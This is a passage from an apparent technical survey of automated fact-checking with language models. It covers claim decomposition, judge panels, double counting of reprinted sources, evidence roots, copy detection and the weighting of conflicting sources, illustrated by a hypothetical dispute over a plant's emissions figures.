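The error grows with the number of parts. If ten parts each have a probability of 0.95, multiplying gives 0.60, but if they are all true or all false together, the correct probability is 0.95. A system that always multiplies will therefore tend to give detailed claims too low a probability.

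Sanders and Van Durme (2026) tried to account for these connections in *Bonsai*. Their system splits a claim into a tree, so "the hurricane affected Barbuda, Cuba, and Haiti" has one branch for each country. Branches keep splitting until they reach simple claims or a depth limit, and a language model then scores each simple claim from 0 to 100. To account for connections, the system scores one part as usual, then adds that part to the evidence when it scores the other. It tries only one order because trying every order would take far too long on a large tree.

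To score a simple claim, the model starts from a general summary of the evidence and adjusts its score as it reads each item. In one example, it used a news video to score the claim that the first photons would be captured on the Webb telescope's main camera. The score was 30% after the model saw that a rocket was visible, 70% after it saw the telescope in its deployment configuration, and 80% after it saw the telescope's name on the rocket. These observations show only that the video is about the telescope, not that the camera would capture photons, but the model seems to have treated the shared topic as support for the claim. The stored explanations make this mistake easy to find.

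Multiplying the scores penalised answers with more parts, even after the adjustment for connected parts. A detailed answer is less likely to be right in every detail, but in a multiple-choice question it shouldn't lose to a vague one just because it is longer. Sanders and Van Durme therefore averaged the scores when answers differed in length. But an average can hide a part that is probably false. Parts scoring 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 average 0.65, although the whole claim can't be more than 5% likely. Sanders and Van Durme also tried giving GPT-4o all the parts and scores to choose the answer, which makes the last step harder to inspect.

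That last method, letting GPT-4o choose, was the most accurate. On 1,000 school science questions, Bonsai answered 87.7% correctly by multiplying and 95.6% when GPT-4o chose. The best earlier system that showed its reasoning scored 79.2%. GPT-4o alone scored 96.0% on a closely related test, where it didn't have to base its answers on the supplied facts. On questions about television shows, Bonsai scored 65.5% by averaging and 68.8% when GPT-4o chose, while the best ordinary video model in the comparison scored 57.8%.

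On a third test, with only 46 news videos, Bonsai's accuracy rose from 76% to 89% when it used the parts of each claim to decide what to look for in the video. Finding better evidence helped more on this test than GPT-4o's choice of answer had on the other two. All the models are now old.

### GauntletScore in detail

GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson described in November 2026, applies likelihood ratios to ordinary fact-checking. Both are founders and shareholders of Genstrata, which sells GauntletScore.

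The system first identifies the kind of claim and what needs checking. It then sends each part of the claim to several models, called readers, as a typed question, which has a fixed set of possible answers. The published test used three readers from different providers. Readers A and B were commercial decision models, and Reader C was a slower and more expensive frontier model.

The system stores every answer in a ledger, along with its source, its strength and the reader that gave it. It calculates the verdict from the ledger by starting at even odds and multiplying by a ratio for each answer. A partial answer has a weaker ratio than a full one, and evidence from the same origin counts only once. The claim holds only if all its parts do.

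Every ratio has a cap, so that one overconfident reader can't decide the verdict alone. With a cap of 10, for instance, a single answer could move the probability from 0.5 to 0.91 at most. A customer can trace a verdict to the stored answers and passages. But Hobbs and Hinson haven't published the real caps or the other rules, so an outsider can't check whether the weights are reasonable.

Evidence against a claim counts only if two readers agree on it. Reader C joins unless readers A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence, and a weighted vote settles any remaining disagreement. The final verdict is a level such as "Confirmed", "Probably true" or "Leans true". For the benchmark, only "Confirmed" counted as supported.

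On the full LLM-AggreFact test, GauntletScore had a balanced accuracy of 79.51, compared with 77.85 for Reader A alone and 77.34 for Reader B alone. Both differences are statistically significant. Much of the lead came from AggreFact-CNN, the set of news summaries, where GauntletScore beat Reader A by 9.3 points, often by checking a summary one sentence at a time and finding a single wrong detail. That set contains only 57 unsupported claims, of which GauntletScore caught 33 and Reader A caught 21. Without that set, the lead over Reader A falls from 1.7 points to 0.9.

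GauntletScore compares less favourably with Reader C, its strongest model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore scored 80.00 and Reader C alone scored 79.63, a difference that is not statistically significant. GauntletScore also needed Reader C for about four claims in five, so it saved few of the expensive calls. The customer gets a record in addition to the verdict, but the questions, ledger and ratios did not make the system measurably more accurate than asking Reader C once.

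However, the error rates on the same sample show that it made different mistakes. Readers A and C are the decision model and the general model whose error rates appeared earlier.

| System | Supported claims wrongly rejected | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Reader A alone | 10.5% | 32.2% |
| Reader B alone | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Reader C alone | 20.3% | 20.5% |

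GauntletScore raises fewer false alarms than Reader C but misses more unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson attribute this to the rule that two readers must agree before a contradiction counts. They argue that the trade is worthwhile because false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. For a company filing documents with a regulator, a missed error might be worse than a false alarm.

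The ledger also showed which rule decided each verdict. When Readers A and B were confident enough to settle a claim without C, they were right 98.7% of the time. When they outvoted C, they were right in 144 of 175 cases. A rule that compares the numbers in the claim with those in the source did less well, rejecting 107 supported claims and catching 29 unsupported ones. The test has many more supported claims than unsupported ones, so the rule rejected about 0.5% of each group and did roughly as much harm as good.

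The test left out much of what GauntletScore is supposed to do. Hobbs and Hinson switched off its web search and source weighing because the benchmark supplies one text for each claim. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the system would handle a conflict like the one between the Harwick company and the regulator.

### Voting and panels of judges

A simpler method is to ask several models, often called judges, and take the majority answer, although weaker models can outvote a stronger one that is right. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this method with three decision models on five kinds of error. The vote beat the best single model by about one point of balanced accuracy on two kinds of factual error, but did worse on conflicts with a source, contradictions within a text and failures to follow instructions.

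A cascade did better. The strongest model decides unless its confidence is low, and then the claim goes to the next model. This gained 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model on the two types of factual error and on conflicts with a source. On those three, the cascade matched or beat GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, at 1 to 3% of the cost. It gained nothing on contradictions within a text and only 0.7 points on instructions, where the models' confidence predicted their mistakes less well.

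Do Rosario and Atef were more sceptical about relying on confidence. They had a decision model, Jev, check each claim, and passed the claim to the frontier model GPT-6 Astra when Jev's confidence was low. This cascade scored 74.1, about the same as Astra alone (73.8), at a third of the cost. But sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well, although a test with only 495 claims could easily have missed a modest benefit from using confidence. The cascade also wrongly accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra alone.

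Larger panels help less than their size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) measured this for models predicting the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something such as a web page. Sixteen votes carried about as much information as two or three independent ones. Judges that differed in model or prompt also agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real results, so a unanimous vote from such a panel is weak evidence that the answer is right.

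Choosing judges that make different mistakes can therefore improve a panel's accuracy, even if some are individually weaker. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared every possible panel of five or seven judges on four datasets. In all eight cases, some panel that included lower-ranked judges beat the panel of individually best judges, but by less than one percentage point.

A system can learn how much weight to give each judge from examples with known answers, instead of giving every judge an equal vote. RAIM, which Onofri and Di Pietro released in September 2026, does this with ten small open models and logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It also uses the judges' answers to test in advance whether the panel is likely to beat its best member. According to Hobbs and Hinson, RAIM scored about 2.9 points below a frontier model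 across eight benchmarks, at about 1/64 of the price. This result can't be compared directly with GauntletScore's because the tests differed.

Besides labelled examples, the consistency of a judge's scores can help indicate its quality. *VoirDire* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the text in ways that shouldn't matter and measures how much each judge's score changes. Judges whose scores changed more tended to be less reliable, though the link varied between datasets. The method generally gave those judges less weight.

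Learned weights have practical drawbacks. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) notes that a system using them has to call every judge for every claim, whereas a cascade can stop after the first. The weights may also suit the examples they were learned from better than the claims the system later checks. For instance, weights learned on news summaries might give too much influence to a judge that is poor at reading tables of emissions.

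## When do several sources count as independent evidence?

A company states that its Harwick plant cut emissions by 30%, and two newspapers reprint the statement. If a system treats these as three independent sources and gives each a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds that the claim is true rise from even to 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. The company's statement alone would give 0.75. The extra 0.21 comes from what researchers call double counting, since the reprints contain no new evidence about the plant.

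Double counting can reverse a verdict. When the system counted the statement once, the regulator's figure of 8% lowered the probability to 0.13. If it counts all three documents, the odds after the regulator's figure are 27/20, a probability of 0.57, and the system reports that the company is probably right. Five more reprints would raise the probability above 0.99.

People also double counted information from a common source in experiments by Enke and Zimmermann, which Bara (2026) cites in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*.

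### Evidence roots and partial dependence

The obvious remedy is to count evidence roots instead of documents. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for identifying them. Two sources share a root if both reprint one press release, if one paraphrases the other without gathering any facts, or if both rely on the same dataset. They have different roots if they are based on separate interviews, experiments or measurements, even when these concern the same event. An article that only reports that many outlets have confirmed something adds no root.

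A second report from the same original source can still add some evidence. Suppose a reporter from a third newspaper visits the plant and reads its fuel bills. Her article is partially dependent on the company, which chose the bills to show her, but she might have noticed if they showed no fall. Her errors would be related to the company's but not identical.

Bara defines the extreme case, in which a new report is worthless. Let Θ be the truth, R the reports already counted and Z the new report. The new report is redundant if

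I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, someone who has already read R learns nothing more about the truth from Z. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network creates many identities. The wording doesn't matter. A reprint, a translation and a summary of the company's statement are all redundant to someone who has read the statement.

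### How much dependent sources are worth

Suppose k sources each estimate the same quantity, such as the percentage by which emissions fell. Their errors are equally large on average and follow a normal distribution, and the errors of any two sources have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The k sources are then worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

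independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler.

The formula comes from setting the variances of two averages equal and solving for n. If a single estimate has error variance σ², the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. The average of k correlated estimates has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)r]/k, which is larger than σ²/k because averaging can't remove an error that the sources share.

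Three sources with a correlation r of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent sources. Ten count as 1.8, and the total never exceeds 2, because it approaches 1/r as the number of sources grows. After the first few, another article of the same kind adds almost nothing, while one separate measurement would count in full.

The three Harwick documents have a correlation of 1, so they count as one source and the probability stays at 0.75. If the correlation were 0.5, the combined ratio would be about 3 to the power 1.5, or 5.2, and the probability would be about 0.84. The figures for 0.5 are approximate because the formula is exact only for normally distributed errors, which a yes-or-no claim doesn't have.

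Bara measured the effect in an experiment with more than 20,000 calls to a language model, which read invented documents and reported what it found. A program then combined the reports as if they were independent and gave a range for the true value. When all the reports came from one root, increasing their number from 1 to 32 cut the share of ranges that contained the true value from 94% to 26%, because each extra report narrowed the range but hardly made the estimate more accurate. The problem disappeared when Bara kept the number of reports fixed and increased the number of roots from 1 to 16.

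The model also tended to repeat its own reading mistakes. When it read the same evidence several times, its errors had a correlation of about 0.72. By the formula, 32 such readings count as about 1.4 independent ones.

Teams of research agents therefore have the same weakness as panels of judges. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents can also lose independence by sharing a document collection or search tool. The paper also reports that a model is more likely to adopt another system's error if it already found that wrong answer plausible. Two copies of one model presumably find many of the same wrong answers plausible.

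### Telling a model to count each source once

Developers often deal with double counting by telling the model to count each source once. In November 2026, Shao and colleagues reported testing that instruction on 2,976 small puzzles, each with a known correct probability.

Every puzzle has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two independent sources, each of which issues three reports. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. A program first gives each source a belief, which may be wrong, and then writes three reports that usually match it. A source's three reports tend to be wrong together if most errors come from the belief, and separately if most come from the writing. The researchers used four levels of dependence, measured as the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right. The prompt gave the model all these numbers, which were enough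 to calculate the answer.

One possible puzzle starts at even odds, and all six of its reports are "yes". Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If all six are independent, the odds become 1.86 to the sixth power, or about 41 to 1, and the probability is 0.976. If each source's three reports are copies of one another, the six count as only two independent reports, and the probability is 0.775.

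At a dependence of 0.3, a source's second report adds about half as much evidence as an independent report, and its third adds about a sixth as much. Each source's three reports therefore count as 1.70 independent reports, and the correct probability is about 0.89.

| Dependence within each source | Independent reports that three agreeing reports are worth | Correct probability when all six agree | Probability if each source counts once |
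|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.976 | 0.775 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.89 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The formula for normal errors gives 1.88 and 1.36 in the two middle rows, so it is close but slightly too generous.

Two of the four models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did well without the instruction. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but two of the puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol in all but one. The researchers then told them to use only the earliest report from each source. Both did so every time, and their answers got worse whenever the discarded reports contained real evidence. The loss was largest when the reports were independent. In that case, their average squared error, measured from the correct probability, rose from almost nothing to 0.044. For comparison, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect reasoner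 is 0.133 on the same scale.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did double count. When a source's three reports were fully dependent, it counted them as 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The instruction reduced its squared error by 0.030 in those puzzles but raised it by about the same amount when the reports were independent.

GPT-6 Luna had a different problem. It often repeated the starting probability without using the reports. It rarely followed the instruction correctly, but its answers improved by 0.014 when the reports were independent, perhaps because the instruction led it to use the reports a little more often.

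Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, in which they told the model that a copy adds nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that it should avoid counting too much or too little. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less, by 0.003 instead of 0.030 when the reports were fully dependent. Developers therefore have to test each wording on the model they will use, and the researchers suggest testing with examples whose answers are known.

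The puzzles are much tidier than real evidence, because nobody tells a fact-checking system how strongly two newspapers depend on a company. In a follow-up test, the researchers withheld the exact numbers and described the dependence only in words. Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 when given the numbers. No model could have calculated the exact answer from the words alone, so the drop isn't a failure of reasoning. But the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well a system would handle cases like Harwick, where it has to estimate the dependence itself.

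### Recognising a shared root and still counting it twice

Medical research has the same problem, because one clinical trial often produces several papers. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all the reports of a study and count them as one study.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models do this. One test used the claim that the drug erenumab reduces how often people have migraines. They gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial called STRIVE, a later analysis of the same trial, and the report of a separate trial called ARISE. When asked which of the other two papers came from an independent study, the model chose the ARISE report in all 10 attempts. But when asked in separate calls to combine the main report with the later STRIVE analysis, it marked the analysis as independent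 corroboration in all five attempts. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment.

Telling GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial before combining them largely stopped the double counting. On two further topics, double counting fell from four in five attempts to none, and the model still gave credit to the independent trial. The study covered only five topics and repeated identical prompts, so it can't establish how often models make this mistake. The smaller models gave mixed results and often returned answers in an unusable format.

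Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, reached a similar conclusion from 500 invented scenarios with conflicting sources. A model could identify a feature of the evidence, such as its origin, without using it in its judgment. They also gave models a structured record of the evidence. In two mid-sized Qwen models, adding a principle for weighing the evidence made judgments 39 and 47 percentage points more sensitive to source reliability than the record alone did.

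A system that stores "both newspapers reprinted the statement" may therefore still treat the newspapers as support when it reaches its verdict. It is safer to have a program group the documents by root and apply the ratio once per group, because the program keeps the grouping from one step to the next.

### What reprints do to a model's judgment

Copying is common enough in the news to make this a practical problem. Metales and colleagues found near-copies for 18.9% of 200,000 articles, and these formed about 12,000 groups. Most groups contained two outlets, but 165 contained between 11 and 50. The researchers also used an AI assistant to help label 150 matching pairs by cause. Only eight pairs came from a shared press release, as in the Harwick case, and 27 matched only because they contained the same standard text, such as a login page.

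The researchers then tested whether copies persuade language models. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that a model's only information about them would come from the supplied reports, and asked four models whether each claim was true. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table gives the share they accepted with different sets of reports.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
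|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Three reprints had a large effect on the two small models, and the note made no significant difference to either. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded more to the number of outlets than to the repetition, since it accepted none of the claims when all three reprints came from one outlet. The reprints could raise Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance only a little because it already accepted almost any claim that appeared in a single report.

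Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims when the note identified the reprints as one source. This was an overcorrection, because a model that counted three reprints as one report would have accepted about 64%, Gemini's rate for a single report. With the note, Gemini also rejected every true claim about invented people, apparently because it treated the note as a warning that the story was unreliable. A system that relied on such notes would reject true stories that came from a news agency.

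All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages probably overstate the problem for the best current models. But GPT-5.5, which is newer than all four, still double counted medical papers. Besides adding false confidence, repetition can change which source a model prefers. Metales and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating a less credible source reversed models' preference for a more credible one.

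### Removing copies before the model sees them

Since a note in the prompt didn't help the weaker models, Metales and colleagues tried changing the evidence instead. Their program breaks each article into overlapping sequences of five words and compares the sequences across outlets. If two articles share at least 60% of their combined sequences, the program groups them together. The model then sees only the earliest report from each group.

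They tested this on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. Phi4 accepted 57% of the false claims that outlets had copied from one another when given every report, and 9% when given one report per group. Part of that improvement is circular, because the researchers had used the same detection method to find the copied articles. The share of true claims that phi4 accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points, but Llama 3.2's share fell by 10 points because repetition had also made that model more likely to accept true claims.

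Comparing text identifies copies only when the wording stays similar. The program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. When the researchers had a language model reword 200 articles, the program linked none of them to the originals, and the result was the same with each of the three models they used. Anyone with a chatbot can therefore turn one press release into ten articles that such a program counts as ten sources.

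A second test compares content instead of wording. It treats the later article as a copy if less than 40% of its names, dates, numbers and quotations are missing from the earlier one. This caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. Adding it to the word comparison reduced the share of rewritten lies that phi4 accepted from 67% to 14%. That share rose to 34% when the rewriting model also invented a few extra details.

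Human rewriting was harder to detect. The test caught only 11 of 63 articles that shared a source with an earlier article but had been reworked by journalists. Journalists usually add a name or figure, which makes the article look new. Sometimes the addition is new evidence, as with the reporter who read the fuel bills, but the test can't distinguish a useful addition from an irrelevant one.

Even a good detector is a poor basis for automating the two-source rule that newsrooms use, because a single missed reprint can look like a second source. If the detector catches each copy 92% of the time and its misses are unrelated, the chance that it misses at least one of ten reprints is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Someone spreading a false story can raise that chance by sending more copies. The risk may be lower if the misses cluster. When the researchers generated 20 sets of ten rewrites, the content test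 missed at least one rewrite in only 15% of the sets, compared with the 46% expected if misses were unrelated.

### Tracing where the evidence came from

Bara proved that no method that uses only the reports, however well it compares their text, can always distinguish copies from independent confirmation. Two thermometers that both read 21.4 degrees produce identical reports from separate measurements, while two articles based on one press release may have hardly a sentence in common. One experiment varied the wording and origin of reports separately and counted the groups that a duplicate-removal program found. Changing the wording altered the count by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of original sources altered it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

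A system therefore needs information about where each report came from, such as an agency credit or a sentence beginning "according to the company". Zhao and colleagues built a grader that looks for this information when it assesses the work of search agents. It reads the question, the retrieved pages and the cited answer, then tests whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two cited sources support it, and whether those sources have at least two different roots. Later tests cover conflicts between sources. Grading stops at the first failure, and the grader lists each root it found with its documents so that a person can check the grouping.

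The researchers examined 256 answers that had passed a check for correctness, all from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that traced back to one original source. Those answers would have passed an ordinary citation check. Counting the different websites cited wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because nearly every answer passed that test.

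To test whether models could do this grading reliably, Zhao and colleagues built 1,160 cases from real searches, adding documents and rewriting answers where necessary. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained for the task, gave exactly the right grade in 84% of cases. The best general model they tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, did so in 87% but generated about six times as much text per case. The small model was efficient enough to grade answers during another model's training. When the researchers rewarded that model for highly graded answers, its average grade from a separate judge rose from 2.8 to 4.2 out of 7.

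The data came mainly from Chinese searches on one service, so the 33.2% may not apply elsewhere. The grader is also limited to the pages that the agent retrieved. If both newspapers had printed the Harwick figure without mentioning the company, and the search had missed the company's statement, the matching numbers and phrases would be the grader's only evidence of a common source.

### Shared authors, employers and citations

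Scientific papers rarely copy each other's text, but they list their authors, affiliations and references. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) uses these details to estimate how independent papers are. It checks how many authors the papers share, whether their authors work at the same institutions, and how closely citations link the two papers. It then rates each source's independence as high, medium or low, and gives lower-rated sources less weight in the overall result.

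The team tried the system on a paper by researchers at Kipu Quantum, a company that sells quantum software. The paper claimed that a quantum algorithm had solved certain problems faster than ordinary computers. AutoVerifier collected four papers that supported the work, but each shared at least four authors with the original. Two evaluations by outside groups tested the claim directly, and both contradicted it. A simple count would have favoured the claim four to two, but the system found no independent support for it and rejected it.

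Overlapping authors are only a rough sign of dependence. A team that repeats its experiment on new equipment produces some new evidence, even with the same authors. Two teams with no authors in common may also have relied on the same faulty dataset. AutoVerifier rated one of the two critical evaluations as only moderately independent because it came from a competitor, D-Wave, although other researchers could repeat its test. These judgments seem reasonable, but Du and colleagues report only this one case, so nobody knows how often the ratings are right.

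### Sources that coordinate without copying

All these methods look for signs that one report came from another or that two reports share an origin. Sources that privately agree to publish the same falsehood and then write their own articles may leave no such signs. In the test by Metales and colleagues on real articles, phi4 accepted 62% of these coordinated lies with every report visible and 61% after the program removed copies. A rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources let through 99%.

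The researchers suggest that systems also use the clues journalists rely on, such as who owns an outlet, when each article appeared and whether several articles contain the same mistake. Financial links are another clue. AutoVerifier compares authors' names with company records. In the quantum case, it found that all six authors worked for the company that sold the algorithm, a competing interest the paper had not declared. If a consultancy and a trade association both confirmed the 30% cut at Harwick in their own words, text comparison would count them as two new sources. A search of payments and memberships might show that the plant's owner had funded both.

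## How are sources weighed when they disagree?

The company reports a 30% cut at Harwick and the regulator reports 8%, so the verdict depends on how much weight each source gets. For a yes-or-no claim, a likelihood ratio can express that weight. A source that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, for a claim it supports and 1/9 for a claim it contradicts. A ratio of 3 for the company corresponds to being right 75% of the time, and the earlier ratio of 1/20 for the regulator corresponds to being right about 95% of the time.

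If the regulator is right 90% of the time, the probability that the 30% claim is true rises from 0.13 to 0.25. It rises to 0.75 if the system wrongly counts the two reprints as separate sources. With correct counting, the regulator's claim is more probable as long as the regulator is right more than 75% of the time. Counting the reprints raises that threshold to about 96%.

A system should first check whether the sources really disagree. It can then weight each source by its type or its record, or estimate the weights from the conflicting claims themselves.

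### Conflicts that aren't about reliability

Both Harwick figures could be correct. If the plant's output rose by 31% while its total emissions fell by 8%, its emissions per tonne of product fell by 30% (0.92/1.31 = 0.70). The company might also have used a different baseline year, or left out a building that the regulator included.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes several kinds of conflict between sources. Two sources may give the same measurement in different units, such as 29,029 feet and 8,848 metres for the height of Mount Everest. They may also differ in how specific they are, as when Barack Obama's birthplace is given as Honolulu, as Hawaii or as the United States, all of which are correct. Sometimes one source is out of date. Some questions also have several right answers, such as who wrote a book with two authors.

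To detect such cases, a system can record what each figure measures, along with its unit, period, baseline and the sites it covers, and compare these details before comparing the numbers. If the details differ, the system should convert the figures or split the claim. For Harwick, it might report that total emissions fell by 8% and emissions per tonne by 30%.

A language model can nearly always generate an explanation that would reconcile two conflicting numbers, so the system should look for a passage that confirms the explanation. It can also test the explanation with arithmetic. For example, two sources may report different percentage changes in a company's emissions, perhaps because one measures total emissions and the other measures emissions per tonne of output. If the company's annual report shows that output was flat, that can't explain the gap, because both measures would have changed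 by the same percentage.

### Tiers and track records

The simplest way to weight sources is to sort them into fixed tiers, with official statistics near the top, for example, and anonymous posts near the bottom. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this idea to search by multiplying each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its source type. In a hypothetical case, a press release with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.45, and a regulator's table with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.9 scores 0.54, so the table ranks higher.

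Models differ in the kinds of sources they find. *WildSEEK* (2026) reports that, of three models, GPT-5.4 retrieved the highest share of highly credible pages and Gemini 3.1 the lowest. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), models failed to choose suitable sources at rates ranging from 8.0% for GPT-5 to 33.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, and those that cited more official pages did better. However, models that reported their sources faithfully tended to pick less authoritative ones, so a system needs to check both whether a source is authoritative and whether it is reported faithfully.

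Ranking sources in tiers treats all sources of one type alike, while a track record measures how reliable each source has been. If later audits confirmed 18 of a regulator's last 20 figures, the system could estimate the regulator's reliability at 90%. Short records need caution, because a source that was right both times it was checked could still be wrong the next time. One common correction adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record, which lowers that source's estimate from 2/2 to 3/4.

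Reliability also varies by subject. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) describes DART, a method that accounts for this by scoring each source separately on each subject. The Harwick company, for example, may be reliable about its sales but not about its pollution.

### Estimating reliability and truth together

Most sources have no record of checked claims, so truth discovery methods estimate their reliability from the conflicting claims alone. These methods assume that reliable sources tend to give true answers and that true answers tend to come from reliable sources. This reasoning is circular, so a program starts with a guess, usually that all sources are equally reliable, and alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the sources' reliability until neither changes much.

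The approach goes back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), in which Dawid and Skene set out to estimate how often observers made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Their method calculates the probability of each possible answer from the observers' estimated error rates. It then re-estimates the error rates, weighting each possible answer by its probability, and repeats both steps. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the model's key assumption is that observers' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed.

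Li and colleagues illustrate truth discovery with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland | Virginia |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai | Tie |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
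| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right every time, but the program's input doesn't include that fact. The program starts with a simple vote, which settles every birthplace except Gandhi's. Source 1 matches two of the five winning answers, and Sources 2 and 3 match four each, so their estimated reliabilities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The majority is wrong about Obama, which lowers Source 2's score and raises the other two.

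If the program repeats the vote with these reliabilities as weights, Kenya gets 1.2 and Hawaii gets 0.8. Kenya wins again, the reliabilities stay the same, and the program stops with a wrong answer that seems confirmed.

A different formula for the weights wouldn't solve the problem, because Sources 2 and 3 have the same pattern of agreement. Each is outvoted once, Source 2 on Obama and Source 3 on Washington. A program that starts with equal weights therefore has no basis for giving Source 2 more weight than Source 3. Li and colleagues list all six correct birthplaces as the result of truth discovery, but a program would need further information to reach them.

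Larger tests show the same dependence on the majority. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, tested 12 methods on synthetic data with 50 sources and 1,000 questions. Almost every method was close to perfect when 80% of the sources were always right, but most did worse than random guessing when 80% were always wrong and each question had only a few competing answers. They improved as the number of competing answers grew, presumably because the unreliable sources then agreed less often.

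Majority voting can do better than these methods. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case that doesn't fit Dawid and Skene's model, with two groups of workers and two types of question. As the number of questions grows, the error rate of majority voting falls much faster than that of Dawid and Skene's method.

Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known answers can improve the results. If someone had told the program where Obama was born, Source 2 would have had the highest score from the start. Because of that source's weight, the program would then have chosen Porbandar as Gandhi's birthplace, and all six answers would have been correct.

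Language models may also help resolve conflicts between sources, partly because they can match "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" as the same person. Kucuk and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conflicting data about books, films and flights, and with the best prompts it beat four older methods, including DART, on all three datasets. But the model may have learned in training who wrote the books and directed the films, and that knowledge wouldn't help with new emissions figures.

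Truth discovery also needs sources that cover many of the same questions. One company statement and one regulator's figure aren't enough to tell which source is more reliable, but figures from both for hundreds of plants might be.

### How language models choose between sources

Many systems give a language model the conflicting passages, which leaves implicit how much weight each source gets. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured this weighting in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They created 7,440 pairs of equally plausible conflicting facts by changing one detail, such as a date of birth, in each description of a fictional person, building or event. They then measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the two versions to invented sources.

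Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

Repetition could reverse this ranking. When two social media users gave the same answer in separate tables and a government agency gave a different one, all 13 models favoured the users. The second table shifted the probabilities by an average of 34 percentage points. Repeating one user's table shifted them by almost as much, 30 points, although it added no source. When a single table named both users, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text, which suggests that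 two reprints of the Harwick statement could outweigh the regulator.

Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success training a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. In that comparison, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government information over unsourced information. The researchers tested the training only on this model, and they note that removing the duplicates would also have worked in such a simple setting.

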